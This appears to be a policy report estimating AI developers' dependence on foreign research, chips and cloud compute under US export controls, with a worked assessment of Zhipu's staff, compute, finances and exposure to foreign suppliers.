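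Developers' shares of downloads vary with model size. In *The ATOM Report* (2026), DeepSeek had 47% of tracked downloads of models with at least 250 billion parameters, while Qwen led among models under 10 billion with 44%. Large models are more useful as substitutes for Claude or GPT, while small ones are cheap to adapt and run.

None of these figures measures use by companies outside China. Researchers in China wrote some of the papers, and one company's automated systems may download the same model thousands of times. An assessor of a particular company should look for its statements, the licences it includes with its products and the models from which its own were derived.

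Under the withdrawal test, most foreign users would lose little at first, because they could keep running the weights they have. A research group could switch to Gemma or GPT-OSS for its next paper. A company that sells a product based on Qwen would have to adapt and test a replacement, which might take weeks or months. Companies that rely on each new Chinese release to keep up with closed models would lose the most.

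### Whether nationality still matters

The history of Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, supports the view that open publication makes national dependence almost meaningless. A small group of researchers, led by an American, published it in 2024. Moonshot adapted it for large language models in 2025, and DeepSeek used it in V4 and V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek can keep using it without further access to either group, and American companies can use Moonshot's improvements as freely as DeepSeek can.

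The opposing view is that leading companies now keep more of their best ideas secret, so access to their staff and products matters more. Epoch AI argues that many of the most notable innovations came from the companies with the most compute, citing modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws (rules for predicting how models improve with size and data) and reasoning models. If those companies stop publishing, everyone else may have to rediscover their methods.

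The dates of the works used in V4.1-Flash partly support both views. Nine of the 14 foreign works appeared before 2025, five in 2025 and none in 2026. The newest of Google's four is from 2023. All four works from other Chinese organisations appeared in 2025 or 2026. DeepSeek therefore seems to be learning less from American companies' papers and more from its Chinese rivals', as one would expect if the Americans were publishing less. But this is only one reference list, and researchers have had more time to show that older methods work.

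If DeepSeek had lost access to all foreign research at the start of 2025, it would have had to build V4.1-Flash without five of the 30 works. The most important of these was probably Nvidia's number format, and DeepSeek's engineers found they could simplify even that. Losing new papers might therefore have delayed the model by weeks or a few months.

DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro's reasoning trailed the leading closed models by about 3 to 6 months. Secret research may explain part of that gap, but DeepSeek also had much less compute. If an American company publishes nothing, a Chinese rival can trail it without depending on its papers. The American company can still withdraw access to its models, and governments can make it harder for its researchers to move.

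## Measuring dependence on foreign chips and cloud services

When a foreign supplier withdraws, a company keeps the chips it owns, although they wear out and it may be unable to buy more. If the company rents compute, the owner can switch it off in a day. To apply the withdrawal test to hardware, an assessor has to find out where the chips a company uses are located, who owns them, and which suppliers and governments could cut off access to them.

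### Where supply can stop

*人工智能计算主权* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu) separates three levels of control over AI compute: the country where a data centre stands, the nationality of its owner, and the nationality of the company that sells the chips. Dividing these levels further helps when assessing a single developer.

| Layer | Example | What a cut-off stops | When the loss starts |
|---|---|---|---|
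| Chip design | Nvidia (United States) | New chips and software updates | At the next delivery |
| Manufacture | TSMC (Taiwan) | New chips from every designer that uses its factories | When stocks run out |
| Memory | SK Hynix (South Korea) | New chips that need its memory | When stocks run out |
| Maintenance | Chip and server makers | Repairs and spare parts | Gradually, as parts fail |
| Location | A data centre in Malaysia | All use of the site | The same day |
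| Owner | An American cloud company | Rented capacity | When the owner ends the contract |
| Law | US export controls | Whatever the law covers | On the date the law sets |

A few companies dominate the early layers of the chip supply chain. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins describe Nvidia as the leader in design and TSMC as dominant in manufacturing. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require.

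A company can depend on several countries for the same chips. Suppose a Chinese company rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia from a Malaysian firm. The Malaysian government can close the site, the firm can end the lease, and the United States can stop the firm from getting more chips. An assessor should therefore calculate separate shares of the company's compute for foreign location, foreign ownership and foreign chip supply. These shares may not add up to 100%, because the same chip can count toward more than one.

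Location and ownership both matter, partly because a state can regulate what happens on its territory and what its own companies do abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% when weighted by investment, because their projects were larger. No operator could be identified for another 36% of the investment, so the true American share of investment in these projects could be anywhere from 48% to 84%. The sample also covers China poorly, and adding the missing Chinese projects would lower the American share.

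### The Oxford map of cloud regions

Lehdonvirta and two colleagues made the first map of where developers can rent AI chips. In October 2023, they listed every cloud region run by Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. A cloud region is a group of connected data centres in one area, and customers choose which region runs their work. The researchers then checked the companies' websites and customer interfaces to see which regions offered any of five Nvidia chips. They also interviewed ten experts to help explain the results.

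They found 187 cloud regions in 39 countries, of which 101, in 30 countries, offered at least one of the chips. China had 27 of these 101 and the United States had 22, but China's chips were older. Eighteen American regions offered the A100, released in 2020, compared with nine Chinese ones. Eight American regions offered the newer H100, and the only other region that did was in the Netherlands.

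Lehdonvirta and colleagues called countries with A100s or H100s the "Compute North", because those chips are suitable for training. This group included 15 countries besides the United States and China. Another 13 countries, the "Compute South", had only the V100, a 2017 chip better suited to running finished models. The rest of the world was a "Compute Desert", with no AI chips to rent from these six providers.

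The map's main weakness is that it doesn't show how many chips a region has. A region with 50 A100s counts the same as one with 50,000, and none of the experts could or would give numbers. The study also left out Google's TPUs and all private clusters.

A 2025 update covered nine providers, including three from Europe. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that it found 225 regions, 132 of them with AI chips, in 33 countries. Of those countries, 24 had chips suitable for training. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* gives the owners' nationalities, which produce a very different ranking:

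| | AI cloud regions on its territory | AI cloud regions its companies own |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | 87 |
| China | 22 | 39 |
| Europe (territory column: EU only) | 27 | 6 |
| Elsewhere | 57 | 0 |

The EU has slightly more AI regions than the United States, but European companies own less than 5% of the world total. The last row shows zero because the census included no providers from other parts of the world. Chip suppliers are even more concentrated, with American companies supplying over 95% of AI chips according to Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, which summarises the Oxford work.

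The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has since automated the method. Its *AI compute* describes software that queries the providers' systems and sorts each location into a tier by the best chip it offers. The top tier includes both Nvidia's A100 and B300, though the B300 has about eight times as much 8-bit computing power. The data don't yet cover Oracle, CoreWeave or Huawei. An assessor can use these maps to find where a company might rent replacement chips, but has to ask the providers how many are available.

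### Calculating the loss

The calculation starts with a list of the company's compute by supplier. For each cut-off, the assessor estimates how much of each entry would stop working and how quickly the company could replace it:

share lost = sum of (each supplier's share × the fraction of it that stops)

months to replace = installation time + compute lost ÷ new compute available per month

A hypothetical Chinese laboratory has 100,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) of compute. It rents 50,000 H100e of Nvidia chips abroad, owns 30,000 H100e of Nvidia chips at home, and has 20,000 H100e of domestic chips. It therefore relies on Nvidia's designs for 80% of its compute and on foreign data centres for 50%.

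Suppose the laboratory can buy 3,000 H100e of licensed Nvidia chips and 2,000 H100e of domestic chips each month, and that new chips take three months to install. If nothing goes wrong, it will have 145,000 H100e after a year. The table compares that with three cut-offs:

- Cloud cut-off: foreign data centres stop serving the laboratory.
- Nvidia cut-off: Nvidia stops selling and repairing chips in China, but the foreign data centres stay open. Without spare parts, 8% of the laboratory's own Nvidia chips fail each year.
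- Full cut-off: both happen, and foreign companies also stop supplying memory to the domestic chipmaker, which halves its deliveries.

| | Lost at once | Compute after a year (H100e) | Shortfall against the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cut-off | 0% | 145,000 | – |
| Cloud cut-off | 50% | 95,000 | 34% |
| Nvidia cut-off | 0% | 115,600 | 20% |
| Full cut-off | 50% | 56,600 | 61% |

After the cloud cut-off, the laboratory needs 13 months to get back to 100,000 H100e. It would otherwise have kept growing, so it stays 50,000 H100e behind its plan, which is ten months of deliveries. The Nvidia cut-off removes no chips on the first day, so a count of working chips would not show it. The damage comes from the chips the laboratory can no longer buy. After the full cut-off, returning to 100,000 H100e takes just over five years.

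The full cut-off does much more harm than the cloud cut-off because it also reduces the replacement compute the laboratory can buy from 5,000 to 1,000 H100e a month. An assessor who treats each supplier separately will miss this effect, so at least one scenario should combine the cut-offs that a single government could impose together.

### US controls since 2022

How likely each cut-off is depends mostly on US law, which has changed repeatedly.

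| Date | Main change | What Chinese companies could still get |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence needed for A100 and H100 | A800 and H800; rented chips |
| October 2023 | Controls extended to A800 and H800 | H20; rented chips |
| April 2025 | Licence needed for H20 | Weaker chips; rented chips |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for H200 | H200 with a licence; rented chips |
| November 2026 | Licence needed for large-scale rental | H200 with a licence; small rentals |

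After the October 2022 export controls, Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to stay within the limits. The October 2023 rule restricted those chips too. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that the rule also required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to a company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. This left some doubt about whether the licence requirement based on headquarters still applied, until the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in May 2026 that it did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026).

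Nvidia then sold China the H20 until April 2025, when the US government began requiring a licence for that chip too. In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming it would refuse licences for chips like the H200 and began considering each application on its merits (Mayer Brown, 2026). The rule caps shipments of a chip to China at 50% of the number shipped for use in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). As American buyers move to newer chips, that limit could leave little room for further H200 sales to China.

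While US export controls barred Chinese companies from buying certain chips, the companies could still legally rent the use of those chips in other countries, such as Malaysia. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export.

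A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 now requires anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips to get a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule covers chips that change hands later and chips built into foreign-made equipment. It also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

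"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100e, or 300 of Nvidia's B200s. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells in Indonesia would be more than seven times the threshold. A cluster just below the threshold could repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run in about five months, but training the two V4 models would take about a year and a half.

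A Chinese company could try to spread its work over many small clusters, but the rule counts linked data centres together if they share resources and work as one. Before the rule, Tan warned that renters could also hide behind shell companies, and that BIS already struggled to enforce its hardware controls. Tan also notes that a sale to a company operating in the United States isn't an export. Chinese companies might therefore try to rent there, although US agencies could watch them more easily.

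Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", which could prevent them from buying chips for any customer. Most large operators have a strong reason to drop their Chinese customers, even if BIS can't force them to. This may already be lowering rents. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) links to reports that Asian data centres were looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones, and that the hourly rent for a B300 fell 7% in November, to $7.19. Falling AI share prices could also have contributed.

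Frequent changes in US export rules limit how far ahead an assessor can forecast dependence. Chinese companies could legally buy the A800 and H800 for about a year, and the H20 for little longer. BIS filed the remote-access rule only three days before it took effect. An estimate of dependence should give the date of the rules it assumes, and any forecast beyond a year should include at least one rule change.

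### Moonshot's exposure

Moonshot seems to be one of the developers most exposed to the new rule. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026), a summary of Reuters coverage, reports that Moonshot rents its training compute and prioritizes foreign providers. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, according to people familiar with the matter cited by The Business Times. The company expects the gap to grow to a year or longer if it loses all its foreign compute. The formula for delay gives at least six months per model in that case.

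The expectation also gives a rough idea of how much compute Moonshot rents abroad. If each major model takes a fixed amount of compute, and compute sets the pace of releases, doubling the time between releases means that Moonshot would have about half as much compute as before, like the hypothetical laboratory after the cloud cut-off. But the company may have assumed that it could rent some replacement compute in China, in which case it would be losing more than half of what it uses now. It may also be planning larger models, which would take longer even without a loss of compute.

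The sources were anonymous, and Moonshot might have reason to overstate the delay to argue that the rule harms customers and suppliers, or to understate it to reassure investors. The forecast also assumes a total loss of access, which won't happen if BIS grants some licences or small rentals continue. Six months is therefore a plausible upper estimate of the delay from partial enforcement, though a complete cut-off could cause a longer one.

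Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, estimates that Chinese models could be up to nine months behind their competitors. That figure combines the effects of export controls, immature Chinese chips and the crackdown on distillation, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from hardware.

### How far Chinese chips can replace Nvidia's

DeepSeek owns its clusters, so the rule on renting affects it less. But Liang Wenfeng's leaked remarks to investors suggest it still relies on Nvidia, since he counted its fleet in Nvidia chips. DeepSeek's planned Huawei cluster would provide less than two-thirds of the roughly 125,000 H100e he thought were needed to train the largest models.

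Chinese chips can most easily replace foreign ones in inference. Each copy of a model runs on a small group of chips, so a company can add groups one at a time, and a broken chip interrupts only the users of its group. Huawei's disadvantage in computing power also matters less when memory speed is the limit. Engineers have to adapt each model to Huawei's software, but the adapted model can then serve millions of users. DeepSeek already uses Huawei chips for inference.

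Training is harder than inference because thousands of chips have to work together. If each chip fails once every 50,000 hours, a run on 10,000 chips will have a failure every five hours, and engineers must replace the chip and restart from a saved version. If the chips fail five times as often, the run stops every hour. The random crashes that MERICS reported for Huawei's chips in 2025 therefore matter much more in training than in inference. Slow connections between chips also delay the whole run.

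Training on Huawei's chips is still possible. Huawei trained PanGu-α on its own hardware in 2021, and researchers have since post-trained DeepSeek's V4 models on Huawei chips. It is unclear how much slower and more expensive training the largest models is on these chips.

An assessor can allow for the difference by multiplying domestic H100e by a separate factor for each task. Suppose, for illustration, that the hypothetical laboratory's domestic chips do only 60% of the training work their specifications imply. Its 100,000 H100e are then equivalent to 92,000 for training, and the cloud cut-off removes 54% of that. Replacing the lost 50,000 with domestic chips alone would take 83,000 domestic H100e, or 42 months of deliveries. For inference, if the domestic chips do all the work their specifications imply, it would take 25 months. The best way to measure the factor is to run the same job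 on both kinds of chip and compare the total time, including restarts.

The number of chips China can make may be a greater limit than their quality. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a blog post by a company that installs AI hardware, reports that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026, but estimates that China could produce enough high-bandwidth memory for only 275,000 to 300,000. It also estimates that 5–20% of Ascend chips come out of the factory working, compared with 60–80% of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The post gives no method for these numbers, so they are a rough guide at best.

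If each 910C is worth about 0.75 H100e, annual output of 600,000 chips equals 450,000 H100e, and output of 275,000 to 300,000 equals about 206,000 to 225,000. At those rates, replacing the roughly one million H100e that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies rent abroad would take about two to five years of Huawei's entire output. Other customers also want those chips, so a developer that loses its rented compute can't assume that Huawei will have any to sell. When a company announces a switch to domestic chips, an assessor should look for a delivery schedule and check where the memory comes from.

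Introl also points out that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips have a lower TPP than the 910C, and calls this a regression. That may be true for training, but a chip with less arithmetic power and faster memory can be an improvement for inference, so TPP alone isn't enough to judge whether the newer chips are worse.

### American developers and Taiwan

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, a larger share than the hypothetical Chinese laboratory does, but their main providers are American and subject to the same government as they are. The share of compute rented therefore overstates their foreign dependence. A dispute with a provider could still hurt either company, especially Anthropic, which relies heavily on Amazon's Indiana campus, but that is a commercial risk and should be assessed separately.

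AI companies' foreign dependence comes from chip manufacturing. TSMC makes the main AI chips for Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Anthropic uses all three chip families, which protects it if one designer runs into trouble, but not if Taiwan's factories stop. High-bandwidth memory is another shared weakness, since SK Hynix accounts for about 60% of the world's supply, according to Introl.

If deliveries from Taiwan stopped, an American developer would keep the compute it already had but miss its planned growth, as in the Nvidia cut-off. A developer that planned to quadruple its compute in a year, as OpenAI roughly did in 2025, would end the year with 75% less than planned if it received no new chips. That shortfall is larger than the hypothetical laboratory's after the full cut-off because the American developer had planned to grow much faster.

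Chips already in warehouses or on their way to data centres would reduce the damage by providing a few more months of growth, and TSMC also makes some advanced chips in Arizona. Every rival that relies on TSMC would suffer too, so a developer's position relative to other American companies might barely change. Chinese developers would gain ground to the extent that they use chips made in China. An assessor should therefore report both the absolute loss and the loss relative to each rival.

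### European developers and American clouds

A European developer can depend on foreign companies at almost every layer of its computing supply. It may rent Nvidia chips, made in Taiwan, from an American company's data centre in Frankfurt. Germany has authority over the building, but the owner also has to obey American law. The US Cloud Act of 2018, for example, lets American law enforcement demand data from American companies wherever they store it.

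Suppose such a developer has 20,000 H100e of compute, 80% of it in American clouds and 20% on Nvidia chips it owns. The developer would lose 16,000 H100e at once if the cloud companies withdrew, but nothing at first if the United States only stopped selling chips to Europe. Replacements for the lost cloud compute would be hard to find, since European companies own only 6 of the 132 AI cloud regions in the 2025 Oxford census. Smaller local providers outside the census could supply some of the missing compute.

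Public supercomputers could replace part of the lost compute. LUMI, in Finland, belongs to a group of European governments and has 11,912 chips from the American company AMD. At about 0.2 H100e each, the chips provide roughly 2,300 H100e, or about a seventh of what the developer would lose. Researchers also share the machine, so one company could use only part of it. A developer using LUMI would still depend on an American chip designer, though not on an American owner.

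Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that the "sovereign" cloud services American companies now sell in Europe can increase local control over infrastructure and data but often only rearrange dependence. An assessor should ask who can switch the service off, who supplies its updates and whether it would keep running if the American parent had to stop supporting it. The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act similarly sorts providers into four tiers, according to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?*, with standards for European ownership and location that depend on how sensitive the infrastructure is.

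A cut-off is much less likely for a European developer than for a Chinese one, but it is possible. The AI Diffusion Rule would have extended licensing worldwide, although BIS never enforced it and formally withdrew it in November 2026. Suppose the chance of losing American clouds within a year is 60% for the Chinese laboratory, which would lose 50% of its compute, and 2% for the European developer, which would lose 80%. Their expected losses are then 30% and 1.6% of their compute. These probabilities are invented, and an assessor's will also be guesses. It is better to publish the probability and the size of the loss separately, because a developer that would lose 80% of its compute may want a backup even if the chance is only 2%.

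## A full assessment of one company: Zhipu

Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, is a Beijing company that develops the GLM series of language models. According to TechCentral, it grew out of research at Tsinghua University. It listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, so an assessor can check far more about it than about DeepSeek or Moonshot. Its latest accounts, in the *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), are unaudited but detailed enough for most of the steps.

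| Million yuan | 2024 | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 312 | 191 | 954 |
| Research and development | 2,195 | 1,595 | 2,131 |
| Loss | 2,958 | 2,358 | 2,072 |
| Cash at end of period | 2,268 | 2,552 | 3,994 |

The evidence suggests that Zhipu has an experienced team, modest computing power and, since July 2026, more money than it can quickly spend on chips.

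### The team

Zhipu had 981 permanent employees in June 2026, up from 883 a year earlier. Of the 883, 657 worked in research and development, 145 in sales and marketing, and 81 in management and administration. If the research share stayed at 74%, Zhipu had about 730 research staff in June 2026. The number would be 657 if none of the 98 additional employees were researchers and 755 if all of them were, so a range of 650 to 760 covers the likely cases unless Zhipu moved many people between departments.

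The headcount leaves out Zhipu's student research interns and the university researchers in its joint laboratories, both of whom may matter. The most important of these laboratories is with Tsinghua's Knowledge Engineering Group. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor, belongs to the group of shareholders who controlled about 33% of Zhipu before it listed. Some of the people who developed the GLM models may therefore be at Tsinghua and not employed by Zhipu.

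The author lists of the GLM reports provide some evidence of continuity among Zhipu's researchers. Aohan Zeng is named first on both the 2022 GLM-130B paper and the 2025 GLM-4.5 report. Zhengxiao Du, one of six technical leaders Zhipu presented to investors before its listing, also worked on both models. Zhipu credits Du with more than 8,000 citations, though many are probably to GLM papers. Two of the six leaders hold American degrees, and one of those two worked at Google.

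Pay and share awards cost RMB482 million in the first half of 2026, or about RMB1 million ($146,000) a year per employee. That average includes sales and office staff, so it is a poor guide to what Zhipu pays its best researchers. The company lists the loss of key technical staff among its main risks, as most technology companies do.

### From the computing bill to H100e

Zhipu rents most of its compute. The accounts give no total for computing fees, so the assessor has to work out a high and a low figure.

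Zhipu's research and development expenses and cost of sales totalled RMB2.83 billion in the first half of 2026. Subtracting all staff pay leaves RMB2.35 billion. This is a high estimate of computing costs, because it counts everything else in those two lines, including data and depreciation, as computing.

The low estimate relies on older supplier records. In the first half of 2025, Zhipu's five largest suppliers all sold it computing services, for a total of RMB780 million. That was 46% of its combined research and development expenses and cost of sales in the same period. Smaller suppliers probably sold it computing too. Applying 46% to the 2026 costs gives RMB1.3 billion.

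The accounts convert yuan to dollars at about 6.72, and the half-year had 4,344 hours. For the low price, $1.50 per H100e-hour is slightly less than OpenAI seems to have paid in 2025. For the high price, $3.00 is close to the rent reported for Nvidia's B300 in November 2026, which works out at about $2.84 per H100e-hour. The spending formula then gives the average amount of compute that Zhipu could rent during the six months:

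| Computing bill | At $3.00 | At $1.50 |
|---|---|---|
| RMB1.3 billion ($195 million) | 15,000 H100e | 30,000 H100e |
| RMB2.35 billion ($350 million) | 27,000 H100e | 54,000 H100e |

A middle figure of about 30,000 H100e would be less than 2% of Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025. Chips that Zhipu owns would add little, because all its property and equipment had a book value of RMB855 million in June, of which RMB360 million came from a company it had just bought.

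Zhipu used some of this compute to serve customers through the cloud, which cost it RMB622 million in total. If all of that was spent on compute, between RMB0.69 billion and RMB1.73 billion of the compute bill was left for research, enough for 8,000 to 39,000 H100e. That is 11 to 53 H100e for each of its 730 researchers.

### The cluster of 100,000 chips

In the same document, Zhipu reports running its models on a cluster of more than 100,000 domestic chips but doesn't name the type. An older Huawei chip such as the 910B counts as roughly 0.3 H100e and a 910C as about 0.75, so the cluster could provide 30,000 to 75,000 H100e for inference alone.

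Zhipu's spending looks too low for a cluster of that size to have run for the whole half-year. The RMB622 million it spent on serving cloud customers would have covered only $0.28 to $0.71 per H100e-hour. Chinese chips may be cheap to rent, but it is more likely that much of the cluster came into use over the summer. Zhipu published its figure for the cluster on August 31, two months after the accounts end, and describes GLM-5.3-Flash, released in August, as the first model it served at very large scale entirely on domestic chips.

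User traffic offers a separate check. Before the release, Zhipu put GLM-5.3-Flash on two public platforms under another name, and it processed more than 62 trillion tokens in six days. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, and this model has 18 billion active parameters:

2 × 18 billion × 62 trillion = 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Spread over six days, that would keep about 2,200 H100e busy at full speed, or 22,000 at 10% utilisation. The true requirement was probably lower, because coding tools resend the same text many times and the system can reuse stored results instead of recomputing them. The traffic is therefore consistent with a large cluster but doesn't prove that one exists.

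Adding the cluster to the research compute gives roughly 40,000 to 115,000 H100e for August 2026. This assumes that Zhipu has the whole cluster to itself and uses none of it for research.

### What the models needed

GLM-5.3-Flash also allows a check on training compute. Zhipu gives the size of its training text only as "30T-scale", so 30 trillion tokens is a rounded figure:

6 × 18 billion × 30 trillion = 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

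In February 2026, Zhipu released GLM-5, which has 40 billion active parameters and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. The same rule gives 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the rate DeepSeek achieved with V3, training both models would take about 8.2 million chip-hours, or 1,900 chips running for six months. Zhipu had enough compute for this by any of the estimates.

It also means that final training runs took between 5% and 24% of the research compute, if both runs fell within the half-year. Some of GLM-5's training must have happened in 2025, which would lower the share. Either way, the figures fit Epoch AI's finding that Zhipu spends much more on experiments than on final training runs.

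The rule misses post-training, which is a growing part of the work. GLM-5.3 has the same architecture and number of parameters as GLM-5.2, but it completed over 50% more tasks in Zhipu's own coding evaluation. Zhipu attributes the model's improvement entirely to a month of additional post-training.

### Cash and runway

As with OpenAI, Zhipu's losses are a poor guide to its cash burn. Mo, Pan and Chen report a net loss of RMB4.72 billion for 2025 but an adjusted loss of RMB3.18 billion. Most of the gap probably came from a rise in the recorded value of early investors' redemption rights. This charge used no cash and ended with the listing.

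An assessor can work out the cash burn from the balance sheets, starting with how much the listing raised. Wu and Singh report HK$4.35 billion in *China's Zhipu AI plans to apply for Shanghai's Sci-Tech Board listing*, but that figure seems to leave out an option to sell more shares. The increase in Zhipu's share capital corresponds to 43 million new shares, 15% more than the original offer, which would bring the total to HK$5.0 billion. Changes in shareholders' equity support the higher total, implying proceeds of about RMB4.4 billion after costs.

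| First half of 2026 | Billion yuan |
|---|---|
| Cash, deposits and short-term investments at the start | 2.75 |
| Raised from the listing | + 4.40 |
| Increase in bank loans | + 1.54 |
| Cash, deposits and short-term investments at the end | − 4.50 |
| Cash burned | about 4.2 |

Zhipu therefore burned about RMB700 million a month, twice its reported loss. Much of the difference came from prepayments, mainly for computing, which grew by RMB1.13 billion in six months. Another RMB0.71 billion went into other long-term assets and RMB0.36 billion into buying two companies. Without these three items, the burn would have been about RMB330 million a month, almost the same as in the first half of 2025. But that lower figure understates Zhipu's spending, because its unpaid computing bills also doubled, to RMB1.43 billion.

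In June, the company had enough money to last between 6 and 14 months. In July it sold 19.78 million new shares, just over 4% of the company, at HK$1,588 each. That was the bottom of the price range reported in The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI launches US$4 billion Hong Kong shares offering* (2026). The sale raised about RMB27.2 billion before costs, six times as much as the listing.

With that money, Zhipu has RMB31.7 billion, or RMB29.5 billion after paying its overdue and current computing bills and the bank loans due within a year. At the first half's rates of spending, RMB31.7 billion would last between four and eight years. But spending will rise, since Zhipu raised the money to spend more. If it burned RMB8.4 billion in the first year and doubled that every year, it would run out in about 2.2 years.

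Zhipu also plans to list in Shanghai. Wu and Singh report that it would issue between 9.1 million and 38.8 million shares but has not set an amount to raise. At the July price, those shares would be worth between $1.8 billion and $7.9 billion.

### Dependence on other countries

In January 2025, the US government put Zhipu on its Entity List, which bars suppliers from selling it American technology without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to and Revision of Entry on the Entity List* (2025) added 11 entities. Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact* reports that the bureau listed ten Zhipu entities that day, and quotes the government as saying they advance China's military modernisation. According to Geopolitechs, officials presume they will refuse a licence.

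Zhipu replied that the listing would make little difference because it has its own core technology. It later told investors that it had bought nothing covered by US export rules since August 2023 and that it rents computing from Chinese cloud companies instead. Both statements can be true while Zhipu still depends heavily on Nvidia, because those cloud companies may use Nvidia chips in their data centres. Zhipu acknowledges that it relies on third parties for computing and that a disruption could harm it.

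Zhipu's known use of Chinese chips is mostly for inference. CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026) describes a shortage of computing power since February 2026 that led Zhipu to put more work into adapting its models to domestic chips. By August, its engineers had tripled the performance of its service on the same hardware, and the company reported that, for coding work, each token cost about as much to produce as on imported chips. The domestic chips may still be slower, since a lower price can offset lower speed. Zhipu names memory capacity and bandwidth as their main limits.

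There is less evidence about training. In January 2026, Zhipu released an image generator, GLM-Image, and reported training it entirely on Huawei chips, but training a large language model is much harder. If all the research compute runs on Nvidia chips and all the inference on domestic ones, Nvidia's share of the August total is between 10% and 57%. If Zhipu has moved its training to domestic chips too, the share could be close to zero.

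Under the withdrawal test, Zhipu would probably lose little on the first day. The only servers it disclosed were in China, so the American rule on rented chips threatens it less than it threatens Moonshot, unless Zhipu has since rented abroad. The damage would come later, when the Chinese cloud companies can't replace or add to their Nvidia chips and Zhipu has to compete with other buyers for Huawei's.

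Zhipu's reliance on foreign research looks similar to DeepSeek's. It built its inference engine on SGLang, an open-source program that began at American universities, and it could keep using its copy. The foreign research Zhipu discusses in its results is mainly scaling laws that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2020 and 2022. Several newer methods it uses, including the connections between layers in GLM-5.3-Flash, build on DeepSeek's work. Losing access to new foreign papers might therefore delay a model by weeks or a few months. Distillation is the larger unknown, because the US agencies that accused Z.ai of it gave no figure for the company.

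### The estimates side by side

| | Range | Best evidence | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research staff, June 2026 | 650–760 | Published headcount | Few people changed departments |
| Average compute, first half of 2026 | 15,000–54,000 H100e | Accounts | Price per H100e-hour |
| Compute, August 2026 | 40,000–115,000 H100e | Zhipu's statement about its cluster | Type of chip, and that no one shares it |
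| Available money, after July 2026 | RMB29.5–31.7 billion | Accounts and completed share sale | No unusual spending since June |
| Runway | 2.2–8 years | Balance sheets | Growth in spending |
| Nvidia's share of compute | 0–57% | Reported use of domestic chips for inference | Which chips do the research |
| Delay without new foreign research | Weeks to a few months | Methods that Zhipu names | Zhipu is like DeepSeek |

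The money estimate is by far the most precise, but it doesn't deserve more weight for that reason, because Zhipu isn't short of money.

### Why the estimates don't add up to a score

Some rankings give a company points for each resource and add them up. A company with ten times the money it needs and half the chips would then look stronger than one with just enough of both, although only the second could train its next model. The scarcest resource sets the limit:

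largest possible model = the smallest of what the compute, the money and the team could each support

A final training run with ten times the compute of GLM-5 would take Zhipu about 56 million chip-hours at DeepSeek's efficiency. If final runs use 10% of research compute and each chip runs 7,000 hours a year, Zhipu would need about 80,000 H100e for research. Renting that many for a year would cost between $1.1 billion and $2.1 billion, less than the roughly $4 billion raised in the July share sale. But Zhipu had only 8,000 to 39,000 H100e for research in the first half of 2026. On Introl's lower estimate of Huawei's production, 80,000 H100e would be more than a third of a year's supply of 910C chips, which many other companies also want.

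Zhipu can convert some of its money into compute, but slowly. The jump in its prepayments suggests that suppliers now want cash in advance, as buyers would expect in a shortage. Zhipu can also hire engineers within months, though a new team may take years to work as well as an established one. Buying a company with an existing team is quicker, and in June Zhipu bought 60% of XCore Sigma, which develops AI infrastructure.

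Skill can also substitute for chips. When Zhipu's engineers tripled the performance of the inference service, it had the same effect on that service as renting three times as many chips. Compute can also be turned into money. Cloud sales brought in RMB825 million in the first half of 2026, with a gross margin of 25%, compared with RMB29 million and a small gross loss a year earlier. The rates of these conversions differ and change from month to month, so no fixed set of weights can represent them.

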